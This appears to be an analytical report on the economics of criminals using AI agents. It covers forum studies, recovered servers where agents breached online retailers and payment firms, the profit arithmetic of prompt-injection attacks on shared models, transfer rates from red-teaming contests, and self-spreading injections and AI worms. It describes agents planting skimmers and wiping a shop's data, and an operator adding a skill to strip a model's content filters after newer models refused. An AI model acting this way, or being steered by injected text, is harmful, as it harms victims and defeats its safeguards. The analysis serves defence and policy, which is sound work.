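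The period the cap covers matters too. A cap of $2,000 for the ten days allows the same total spending as $200 a day, but the criminal can use it all on the first day and keep $500. With no cap, the criminal could take even more before detection or expiry has any effect. At Sysdig's estimate of $46,000 a day, a criminal who could sell all the usage would keep $11,500 from the first day.

These limits barely reduce the value of stored credentials, because a thief can copy them in seconds. If one agent in twenty holds a key that sells for $2,000, stored keys add $100 to the expected value of every hijacked agent and bring the total in the original example to $323. With a cap of $100 a day and a one-day token, the total falls to $125, and four-fifths of that comes from the stored keys. The only ways to remove that part are to replace the keys before someone uses them or to avoid storing them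 with the agent.

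## How far have criminals already moved to using agents?

The largest study of criminal forums found very few people running agents for crime by July 2026. Since then, investigators have recovered two servers on which criminals ran agents that broke into dozens of companies.

### What forum members talk about

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of cybercrime forums and chat channels. They looked for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI model write a program from a plain description). They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

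Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across the topics. A language model had picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI coding. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant, and reading only its picks would have made AI coding look far more common than it was. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

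Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two scenarios, meant as outer limits rather than forecasts. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", someone packages the work of a whole gang into software that one person can run. In "Vibercrime", criminals use AI for coding help and routine jobs, but the same trades still sell much the same things to one another.

They found elements of both, but little disruption outside frauds that criminals had already automated. These were mainly social media bots, some romance scams and websites that exist to collect advertising money. When Google began answering more questions itself and these websites lost visitors, their owners used language models to produce more pages. Members who could already program saved time, while beginners got code they could not repair. The apparent sellers of one "unrestricted" chatbot for criminals admitted that it was "nothing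 more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Safeguards on mainstream models seemed to help. From late 2024, members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Members almost never discussed using agents to set up servers, manage botnets or cash out, and nobody appeared to be selling such a service.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026. The number of matching threads, calculated from their totals, rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000, although part of the increase may come from changes in what the database collects. Forum members had adopted Claude for ordinary programming and were trading "skills", sets of instructions that prepare an agent for a particular task. Agents mostly did dull administrative work and ran bots. Many members announced a finished program and then complained that they could not make money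 from it. The researchers still found no evidence of major disruption to hacking.

### The campaign against online retailers

The security firm Gambit recovered a server that a criminal had been using since July 2026 to attack online shops. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed the campaign from the stolen data, the attack tools, the agents' logs and malicious code that was still running on victims' websites. The operator used three free, open-source agent tools:

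| Tool | Job | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Strix | Scan websites for flaws | GLM 5.2, later DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Cairn | Break in, given an address and a goal | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Hermes | Launch and steer attacks, and carry out some directly | Claude Opus 4.6 |

In the last nine days of August, Strix ran 146 scans on 138 hosts, averaging three at a time. Some of its reports went to Cairn, which worked for hours until it reached its goal, ran out of time or the operator stopped it. Hermes had 121 skills, 78 of them for attacks, and could write new ones itself.

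Cairn chose each step as it went, so it attacked most victims differently. In one case, it entered database commands in the email field of a login page to read the one-time codes that protected accounts. That got it into the administrators' panel, where it uploaded a program through a form meant for images and took control of the server. It then found the password to the company's blog database on a shared drive and took over the blog too.

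Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and breached at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Sela could examine only 48 of the projects, because the other 57 were no longer on the server. If each project had a different target, at least a quarter succeeded. Successful breaches usually took the agents less than a day. For comparison, the average ransomware brand claimed about 24 victims in the whole third quarter of 2026, although many of the retail breaches may have been shallower than a ransomware attack.

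The operator took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies. The agents also installed skimmers, scripts that copy card details as customers type them in. Sela counts five companies with skimmers in the summary, but Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* that Gambit confirmed them at 19 named victims and found them on more than 100 other websites. At an American wine retailer, a scheduled program put the skimmer back every two minutes after the company redeployed its site.

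The agents also made damaging mistakes. At a bicycle retailer, their routine for removing traces destroyed the company's data. This hurt the criminal too, because a shop that suddenly loses its data will look for the cause.

### What a breach cost

The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of a scan. The operator's review covered 101 completed scans, which cost between $3.13 and $79.31 each. A breach cost more because some scans did not lead to one and breaking in required further work by the models.

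By 25 August, the operator had spent $7,005.71 in four weeks at OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The campaign then ran for three more weeks at about twice the daily volume, so Sela estimates a total of $12,000 to $18,000. Dividing the higher figure by the known breaches gives an upper bound:

$18,000 / 27 ≈ $670 per known breach

This is probably far too high, because the spending covers seven weeks and the 27 breaches cover only six days. Sela believes the campaign affected at least tens of other companies. By Sela's estimates, the last three weeks cost between $5,000 and $11,000. Six days at that rate would cost $1,400 to $3,100, or roughly $50 to $120 per known breach.

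Both calculations cover only model use and leave out the operator's time, servers and other equipment, and the cost of turning card numbers into money. The $670 is therefore an upper bound on model costs and a poor guide to the full cost of a breach. Even so, the operator could recover $18,000 by keeping three cents from each stolen card.

### Other cases from 2026

The security firm SOCRadar found a second criminal's server open to the internet. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), this operator also had Strix and Cairn, and SOCRadar has medium confidence that Cairn's agents extracted the card data. The victims were payment companies, which hold card data from many shops. Bureau of AI's *Hackers used Strix and Cairn AI tools to breach payment providers* reports the amount spent on models and the number of organizations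 breached.

| | Retail campaign (Sela) | Payment campaign (ThreatRoundup, Bureau of AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the attacks counted | 10–15 September | 17–25 November |
| Targets | 105 attack projects | 26 companies |
| Organizations breached | At least 27 | 8 |
| Spending on models | $12,000–18,000 over seven weeks | $230 |
| Model cost per breach (calculated) | At most $670, probably $50–120 | About $29 |
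| Unexpired cards stolen | At least 600,000 | 400,250 |

Spending $230 on 26 targets works out to about $9 each, so the $3 in ThreatRoundup's title must come from a different count of targets or costs. The second operator got two-thirds as many unexpired cards for a tiny fraction of the money. Better agents might explain some of the difference, but the choice of victims probably mattered more.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a theft reported in the September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). An attacker who was probably after money broke into an organization's cloud systems, then built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some prepared instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own technical problems and changing internet addresses without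 help. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

Criminals have also used ARTEX, the free testing program that the FBI warned about in November. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its incident responders at Mandiant, links such programs to recent, highly automated break-ins. In *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*, Ofonagoro (2026) reports that Check Point found criminals using ARTEX agents for both kinds of theft. A signing certificate lets its holder mark software as coming from a particular maker, so a thief could use a stolen certificate to make malware look legitimate, or sell the certificate to someone else for that purpose.

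### Why the evidence points in different directions

Timing explains part of the disagreement. The forum data end on 10 July 2026, the month the retail campaign began, and the payment campaign and React2Keys came later. But the six-hour theft happened between April and June. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI's help. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using a model to find a new flaw. Some criminals were therefore well ahead of forum members while the researchers were still collecting data.

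Forum posts contain only what people choose to tell others, and a thief with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. A recovered server, by contrast, holds commands, logs and stolen files. Hughes and colleagues recognize that successful users may stay silent and that closed groups may behave differently, but they argue that a useful new method would normally have produced a visible trade in tools, guides and support.

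That argument is weaker for agents than for earlier criminal tools. Strix, Cairn, Hermes and ARTEX are free, so criminals don't need a forum seller to get them. Similarly, in the forum study, when members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a person, others told them to use the agents that mainstream AI companies already offer.

There are also signs of the trade that Hughes and colleagues expected. Forum members were advertising skills by July, and Bitsight's study of forums up to August found a hacking agent on sale. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* cites Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Google attributes the increase to growing demand, though providers may also have made accounts harder to steal or keep.

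The forum study and the retail campaign also cover different people. Anyone can join the forums in CrimeBB, and many members are beginners. The operator of the retail campaign was clearly more experienced. They asked Hermes to test an administrator password, told it that a script was in the wrong part of a web page, and checked that the malicious code would not stand out. The two sources are easy to reconcile if agents greatly increase what skilled criminals can do but help beginners much less. Hughes and colleagues found this pattern for coding assistants.

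The two recovered servers are a poor guide to how common such operators are. One operator left a server open to the internet, and more careful criminals may never appear in the record. Failed campaigns are probably missing too, since security firms have little reason to report on agents that stole nothing. The servers show that these attacks work, but the forum study is better evidence of what ordinary members do.

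Security firms also profit from alarm, and Hughes and colleagues warn that such firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. According to SiliconANGLE, as of September Google had not seen criminals or spies use a fully autonomous attack system on real targets. Ten weeks later, the November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that agent activity had crossed "a significant threshold". A companion page, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promoted the company's defence product.

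*Google*, an article in The Hill (Mancini, 2026), reports that Google had raised its assessment to "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator still involved. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said the attackers were exploiting unrepaired flaws faster and on a larger scale, without groundbreaking methods. Google did report one step that ran without people, in which agents study software updates, work out which flaw each one repairs and build an attack to exploit it.

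Security companies' commercial interest in exaggerating the threat can't explain all the findings. Gambit found stolen card records and live skimmers, which exaggeration is unlikely to account for. Not all security companies report a radical change, either. Paubox cites 2026 research in which Microsoft, which also sells security products, found that attackers had the same objectives but worked much faster. Most of the activity still consisted of generating text, code or media, for example to write or translate phishing messages or to summarize stolen data.

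### Labour, models and earnings

People still made the important decisions in these attacks, but there were few to make. In the retail campaign, someone typed 1,951 prompts to Hermes over 260 sessions. Assuming for illustration that each prompt took two minutes to think about and type, that is about 65 hours, not counting time spent setting up the tools, reading results and handling the stolen cards. In many of the prompts, they asked Hermes for its judgement, as in "read the report, is there anything worth doing here?"

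Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another break-in with the same division of labour. A person set the objectives and made the important decisions, while specialized agents carried out the work, shared results and adapted. CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) reports that the attack took less than ten hours, compared with about two weeks for a human team hired to test a company's defences.

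The retail campaign is the closest known case to the Stand-Alone Complex. One operator's agents found flaws, broke in, moved between systems and planted skimmers, work that a criminal might otherwise divide among several specialists. But the operator had to assemble the tools and know what to ask for, so the campaign was still some way from a ready-made set of agents that a beginner could buy and use to do a gang's work.

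None of this required the strongest models. Cheap Chinese models did the scanning and most of the breaking in, which fits reports from forum members that DeepSeek's safeguards are lighter than those of American models. Hermes ran on Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models had refused its requests, and the operator added a skill meant to remove Hermes's own content filters. Safeguards kept the operator from using better models but did not stop the campaign. This supports Hughes and colleagues' finding that safeguards create friction, but it also suggests that a capable criminal can work around them if an older or less protected model is good enough.

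The evidence that criminals made money this way is much weaker than the evidence that they stole. The retail operator's cards and skimmers were clearly valuable, but the cards would bring in money only when someone bought or used them. According to ThreatRoundup, SOCRadar had not seen the cards stolen in the payment campaign on sale, although the operator had formatted them the way card shops do.

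TeamPCP, a group that steals from AI developers, has an established way to make money. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the group plants malware in shared software libraries, collects credentials and targets AI coding assistants. It then sells what it steals or works with ransomware and extortion gangs, so its income still depends on other criminals, however much AI helps with the theft.

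The forum members in the Cambridge study made more modest claims. They said their AI-assisted schemes, such as selling machine-written e-books, often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took hours of copying, editing and checking.

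## How do an attacker's returns change when many agents run the same model?

The agents in the retail campaign found a different way into most shops, so the operator paid for more model time with every victim. An attacker who hijacks agents by prompt injection might avoid that repeated expense. If thousands of companies' agents run on the same model, a prompt that fools one may fool many others, and the attacker pays to develop it only once.

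### The argument over Windows

Dan Geer and six co-authors warned of a similar danger in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They pointed out that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so the same viruses and worms could hit most of them at once. They called this a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. The only remedy, they argued, was to avoid depending on one system.

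A trade group close to Microsoft's main competitors published the report. But RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) noted that the research firm Gartner made very similar arguments a few weeks later.

Critics replied that running different systems is expensive. A company with two operating systems has to train its staff on both, test its programs on both and keep up with two sets of patches. If the two systems are connected, an intruder may only need to break into the weaker one. They also argued that uniform systems are easier to fix, because one maker can write a single patch for everybody.

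eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft later decided on a compromise, which was to scramble code in Windows Vista. The product stayed the same, but its layout in memory varied between machines, so an exploit that relied on a fixed layout would usually fail. Geer, who had lost a job after co-writing the 2003 report, felt "total vindication".

Both sides' arguments apply to AI agents. Customers of a hosted model all use the same copy, so the software is more uniform than Windows ever was. But the provider can change that copy overnight, without waiting for customers to install anything.

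### The profit equation with a shared model

The earlier profit equation needs two more terms to cover shared models:

return = p·v·N·[s + t(1 − s)] − F

Here N is the number of agents that read the criminal's text, s is the share of them that run on the targeted model, and p is the probability that the attack succeeds against an agent running on that model. Attack transfer, t, is the success rate on other models divided by p. The expression in square brackets is the attack's effective reach. The equation leaves out the cost per target and the expected punishment. Including them would lower every result below.

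As a made-up example, suppose 200,000 agents read the text, 2% of attacks succeed, each success brings in $40, and the attack costs $50,000 to develop. If the attack reaches all 200,000 agents, the criminal takes in $160,000 before subtracting that cost.

| Situation | Effective reach | Return |
|---|---|---|
| All agents share the model | 100% | $110,000 |
| 25% share it, and the attack works on no other model | 25% | −$10,000 |
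| 25% share it, and transfer is 50% | 62.5% | $50,000 |
| All share it, but a fix arrives after the attack has reached 10% of them | 10% | −$34,000 |

The attack breaks even when it works on about 31% of all agents. If a quarter of the agents run the targeted model, the attack must also work on just over 8% of the others to break even. If only a tenth run it, that figure rises to about 24%. A small amount of transfer between models can therefore cancel out much of the protection of using different ones.

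The share s is measured among the agents a criminal targets, so it can differ from a provider's share of the AI market. A provider's sales also do not show how many agents run on each version of its models, or how many of those agents read text from outsiders. A criminal can choose targets that use the same model. If every customer of one bookkeeping product has an agent built on the same model, s starts at 100% for an attack on those customers, even if few other companies use that model.

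### How well do injections transfer?

The best evidence comes from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, some through hidden instructions and others through direct conversation. Attacks that worked on resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same provider tended to have the same weaknesses. One template, which attackers could reuse by changing only the harmful request, succeeded in 58% of the tasks on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results, Zou says 15–50% of attacks transferred to other models.

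*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest focused on prompt injection, in which 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models succeeded. In 32 of the 41 tasks, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. The organizers then repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The table adds results from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which tested attacks that software had developed against a small open model, Qwen3-4B.

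| Attacks developed against | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The other models | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The other models | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | More vulnerable models | 25–64% |
| Qwen3-4B, by software | Larger Qwen models | 22–36% |
| Qwen3-4B, by software | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |

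CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government centre that helped analyse the data, says attacks that worked on robust models were likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

Dividing these success rates by the success rate on the model the criminal started with gives t. The software-written attacks succeeded 48–61% of the time on Qwen3-4B, their starting model, so t is roughly 35–76% for larger Qwen models and no more than about 4% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The value of t can exceed 100% when the second model is easier to fool than the first.

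A criminal may therefore do best by attacking the most resistant popular model first. Suppose a quarter of the agents in the invented example run on a strong model. An attack developed against it, with 60% transfer to the others, has an effective reach of 70%. Suppose another quarter run on a weak model. An attack developed against that one doesn't work on the strong model and has 40% transfer to the remaining half, so its effective reach is 45%. The first attack brings in $40,000 more, so it is the better choice if its extra development cost is less than that.

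A successful attack might cost much less than that. In the contest, about 1 in 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded (0.5%), compared with about 1 in 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). But contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while a criminal would usually have to guess.

The high transfer rates for Claude Opus 4.5 are also based on only 44 attacks. Contestants could adapt a successful attack for other models, which may have made transfer look more common than it would be for criminals working separately.

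### Old attacks and new attackers

Newer models resist many of the attacks that worked in 2025. Dziemian and colleagues' collection of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six more recent rounds of the contest, held between late 2025 and August 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks transferred from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

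However, Kurakin and colleagues also found that new attacks still worked. They had a group of AI agents search for injections, and some of these succeeded against even the most resistant models tested. Every tested model became easier to hijack as the attacking agents became more capable. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, were especially vulnerable. The injections were meant to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and the team had turned off Gemini's external protections, so a criminal trying to cause a payment might succeed less often.

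The ability to write attacks may transfer better than any particular wording. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), models trained to write injections also succeeded against targets that were not used in their training. For a criminal with such a tool, t may be low for each finished injection, but the next model costs less to attack than the first. In the invented example, attacking a model that runs 15% of the agents brings in an extra $24,000. Writing a separate injection for that model is profitable if it costs less than this, which is the work-averse attacker's rule applied to models.

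AI companies' training methods may also be making their models vulnerable to the same attacks. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimated how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average number needed fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. If each attack cost $50,000, the cost of breaking all eight would have fallen from about $270,000 to $191,000. In a group of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, the average fell from 3.3 to 1.7.

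Testing models one at a time can miss much of this change. In a third group, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the average model's resistance fell by only about 5%. The attacks in these experiments were meant to make models answer harmful requests, and the attackers had full access to the models, so the results are indirect evidence about prompt injection against hosted agents.

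### What one central fix can do

A fast repair can make a uniform group of agents less profitable to attack than a mixed one. In the invented example, the criminal loses $34,000 if every agent uses one model and its provider stops the attack after it has reached 10% of them. If only a quarter of the agents use that model and transfer is 50%, the attack has an effective reach of 40% and earns $14,000 when that provider acts just as quickly but the others do nothing. If every provider acts at the 10% point, the criminal loses $40,000.

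This supports the critics of 2003 only if the fix is early and thorough. If the attack reaches 20,000 agents a day, it breaks even shortly after the third day. Providers may also struggle to notice an attack designed to leave no trace in the agent's reply, as most of the successful attacks in the second contest were.

A criminal may still make money after a partial fix. The contest attacks were about 36% as effective on Gemini 3 Pro as on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a fix with the same effect arrived after the attack had reached 10% of agents in the all-shared example, the criminal would still make about $17,000. A provider that knows the exact wording of an attack can probably block it more completely, but the criminal may have other wordings ready. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. Blocking one of them would probably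 not have stopped the rest.

A large user base can also help the provider, because more victims means more chances that someone will report the attack. Suppose one in every 1,000 successful hijackings leads to a report and the provider fixes the model immediately. The criminal then averages about 1,000 successes before the fix, however many agents run the model. Those successes are worth $40,000, which is less than the $50,000 development cost. If the fix takes one more day and the attack reaches 20,000 agents a day, the criminal gets another 400 successes, which turns a loss of about $10,000 into a profit of about $6,000.

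No provider can fix every copy of an open model that customers run on their own computers. The attack keeps working on each copy until its owner installs a new version, as an exploit does on unpatched software. Open models therefore help criminals in two ways. The ones Kurakin and colleagues tested were easy to hijack, and repairs would reach users slowly.

### When is the shared model the best target?

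A criminal does not have to attack the shared model at all. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate when it becomes a better target than a single organization. The two authors work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They are mainly concerned with banks, but the comparison applies to any group of agents built on one model, which they call a fleet. In simplified notation, attacking the shared model is better once the fleet has more agents than

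K* = (C + A + G) / g

C is the extra cost of attacking the shared model, which should be better defended than a single target. A is the extra expected punishment, since a large attack draws more police attention. G is the gain from attacking one separate target, and g is the average gain per agent in the fleet.

Suppose the shared attack costs an extra $50,000 and adds $30,000 of expected punishment, a single target brings in $1,000, and g is $0.80, as in the earlier example. The threshold is $81,000 / $0.80, or about 101,000 agents. Better defences or heavier punishment raise the threshold.

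In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative example, an attack becomes worthwhile at 35.8 agents for an attacker who wants profit and at 4.7 for one who mainly wants to cause damage. These numbers do not describe any real fleet. They show only that an attacker who cares little about cost or punishment will attack a much smaller one.

Above the threshold, the risk to each agent rises as the fleet grows, because a larger fleet is a more valuable target and the attacker puts more effort into it. With ordinary accidents, by contrast, a larger group makes average losses more predictable, which is why insurance works. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the chance of a fleet-wide attack is 5% for 100 agents and 10% for 200. An attack on the larger fleet would also harm twice as many agents, so the expected total loss is four times as large. The chance keeps rising with fleet size until an attack is certain,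 so each company that adopts the model slightly increases the danger to those already using it.

Their measure of severe losses, the average loss per agent over the worst 5% of cases, shows the same effect. It rises from 0.16 for a single agent to a ceiling of 1.15 at 100 agents. If the chance of an attack were fixed at 3%, the measure would stay at 0.75 for a fleet of any size.

### Why criminals may still prefer small targets

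Nagaraj and Lee expect profit-seekers to spread their attacks mostly over small, poorly defended targets. They assume that a criminal's gain has an upper limit and grows more slowly than the harm caused. In their threshold formula, however, the gain rises in proportion to the number of agents, so the formula fits saboteurs better than profit-seekers.

A thief's gain levels off mainly because cash-out capacity is limited. In the invented example, the attack on a fully shared model produces 4,000 successes worth $40 each. If the criminal's money mules and buyers can handle only 1,000 of them, income stops at $40,000 and the attack loses $10,000. A larger fleet would not make the attack profitable, whatever value the formula gives for K*.

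The extortion gang Cl0p ran into this kind of limit with its MOVEit campaign. Coveware estimates that the campaign hit about 20 times as many organizations as Cl0p's previous one, but only about two and a half times as many paid.

The formula also compares the shared model with only one alternative target, though a criminal may be able to attack several in the same time. The operator of the retail campaign breached at least 27 companies in six days. If a criminal could attack 50 separate targets worth $1,000 each in the time the shared attack takes, and the difference in cost stayed the same, the threshold would rise from about 101,000 agents to 162,500.

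These limits matter less for some kinds of theft. A thief can empty cryptocurrency wallets without using money mules, and can copy credentials in seconds and sell them later. Criminals are therefore most likely to attack a shared model when many of its agents hold wallets or valuable keys, and less likely to do so when the agents can only make reversible bank payments.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that the worst possible losses depend mostly on attackers who want to cause harm, so records of mostly ordinary crime are of little use for estimating them. A forecast that profit-seeking criminals will leave large shared models alone therefore may not hold for saboteurs.

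### Attacks that copy themselves

All these calculations assume that the criminal must deliver the text to each agent. A worm, malware that copies itself from one machine to another, removes that work. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days. But each copy carried the same fixed set of exploits, so owners could stop it by patching the flaws those exploits used.

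Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm that uses an AI agent to work out a separate attack for each machine. They set up an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and connected devices, and gave each machine common, known weaknesses. They then ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, without human help.

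| Average result per run | Number | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | Not applicable |
| Machines on which the worm gained high-level access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 | 61.8% |

The worm ran on an open model small enough for a single graphics processor. When it captured a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model there and used it to direct copies of itself on less powerful machines. The victims therefore supplied the computing power, and no AI company could have cut the worm off. The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

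The 61.8% is not an estimate of what would happen in a real company, where many machines would have no known weakness. Guan and colleagues also deliberately gave the worm no way to hide its activity. It spread slowly, averaging about five generations of copies in a week, and security staff might have noticed it and disconnected machines in that time.

The experiment weakens the case for diversity as a defence. The worm could find a different way into each victim, so the victims did not have to share a flaw. As tailored attacks become cheaper, criminals will have less need for large groups of identical targets, so a shared model will matter less to their profits than the fixed-cost calculation suggests.

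A prompt injection could also spread from agent to agent, for example by making each hijacked agent send the same text to others. Guan and colleagues cite earlier research on self-copying prompts aimed at AI email assistants. Diversity still matters for this kind of attack. If each hijacked agent writes to 30 others and 2% of them fall for the message, each hijacking leads to 0.6 more on average. The outbreak then dies out after reaching a total of about 2.5 hijacked agents for each one at the start, including the original.

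At a success rate of 5%, each hijacking leads to 1.5 more, and the outbreak grows. If only a quarter of the agents share the targeted model and transfer is 50%, the effective reach falls to 62.5%. Each hijacking then leads to about 0.94 more, and the outbreak dies out again, though only after producing about 16 hijacked agents for each initial one. Using a mix of models can therefore stop an outbreak even when the attack transfers fairly well. Dividing a network into separate parts can have a similar effect.

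### What else do agents share?

Two agents can run on different models and still have the same weak point. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) distinguishes several things that AI systems may share, including their training data, the model they descend from, their vendor and the software around them. Changing vendors removes only some of these overlaps, because different vendors' models often learn from the same public data. An owner who uses a second agent to check the first may therefore get less protection than expected. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI systems used to build, defend and test software can fail together in this way, but this still needs direct measurement.

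Plugins can spread an attack across models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested malicious agent skills and found that those developed against one model succeeded 79–97% of the time on others. The attacker's returns from such a skill therefore depend more on how many agents have installed it than on how many run the same model. A company that changes its model but keeps the skill gains little protection.

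The following comparison is inference, apart from the evidence already given.

| What the agents share | What an attacker can reuse | Who can stop the attack | Does using different models help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wording that fools it | The provider, if it hosts the model | Yes, if transfer is low |
| Plugin or skill | Malicious instructions or code | The author, the directory that lists it, or each owner | Very little |
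| Framework, the software that runs the agent | An ordinary exploit | The maker, and then each owner who installs the repair | No |
| Permissions | A plan for making money from the agent | The product's maker or each owner | No |

Attackers can exploit a flaw in an agent framework whichever model the agent uses. As with React2Shell, the web software flaw behind the React2Keys thefts, the attack works until owners install the patch. A criminal might prefer that to a prompt injection that a model provider can block in a day.

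Shared permissions make the results of a break-in more predictable, though they don't help a criminal get in. If a popular product gives every customer's agent the same default permissions, someone buying access to hijacked agents knows what each one can do without checking. A criminal could then sell that access in bulk, as botnet operators sold access to infected home computers.

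## Which criminal trades would grow, shrink or merge?

Someone who has hijacked a thousand agents can sell access to them, hire specialists to exploit them or do the whole job alone. Legitimate businesses face the same choice when they decide to make something or buy it. The economist Ronald Coase proposed in 1937 that firms form when buying in the market is expensive or uncertain. Criminal-run agents make it cheaper to do the work oneself, but it is less clear whether they also make trade cheaper. Much of the forecast depends on how these two costs compare.

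### The cost of dealing with cheats

Trade between criminals has an unusual cost because many sellers cheat their buyers. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) made this argument about open chat channels where people sold stolen card numbers. A seller could take the money and send nothing, then return under a new name when buyers complained. On one channel, 22% of the posted card numbers failed a simple arithmetic check. Because the average card was probably worthless, buyers offered low prices, which drove away sellers with good cards. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car.

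Herley and Florêncio treat cheating as a tax on every purchase. In their illustration, a working card is worth $35 to a buyer who pays $3.50 for it. If buyers insist on doubling their money, 80% of the cards on sale must come from cheats, and each card that works really costs $17.50. The 80% rests on assumed numbers, since none of the studies they reviewed had recorded a completed sale. But the reasoning gives a simple rule, which is inference, for when a criminal should buy:

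P / (1 − q) < M

Whether a buyer hires a criminal depends on the price, the share of sellers who cheat, and the cost of doing the job oneself. Suppose a job costs $400 and one seller in five takes the money and does nothing. The buyer then pays an average of $500 for each job that gets done, which is a good deal if doing it by hand would take $2,000 worth of time. If the buyer's own AI agent can do it for $100, and one seller in five still cheats, no seller charging more than $80 can compete.

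Agents could also reduce cheating by sellers, because a buyer can use an agent to test a thousand stolen logins before paying for the next batch. But testing doesn't show whether the seller has sold the same logins to ten other people. Herley and Florêncio point out that a buyer can shut out rivals only by changing the password, and most banks then email the owner. A buyer of a hijacked agent would have much the same problem.

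Later marketplaces held the buyer's money until the goods arrived and published reviews of sellers. In *Plug and Prey*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) used reviews to estimate sales on eight of these marketplaces between 2011 and 2017, to find out which parts of cybercrime were actually for sale. They expected to find standard goods that suit any buyer, such as denial-of-service attacks. They expected gangs to make tailored goods themselves or trade them in invitation-only groups.

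Most parts of a cybercrime had some sellers, but the choice was narrow and sales were often small. Over six years, criminals spent a little over $8 million on one another's goods and services, while consumers spent nearly $7 million on things like Netflix accounts. Cash-out services had the most listings and the highest revenue. These are minimum figures and leave out affiliate programs and subscriptions, which criminals mostly sell elsewhere, but they suggest that the open trade in technical help was modest before agents arrived. Lusthaus (2025) describes groups organized enough to count as firms operating alongside such marketplaces, including DarkSide, which attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and REvil, which attacked Kaseya the same year.

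### Attacks at scale and chosen targets

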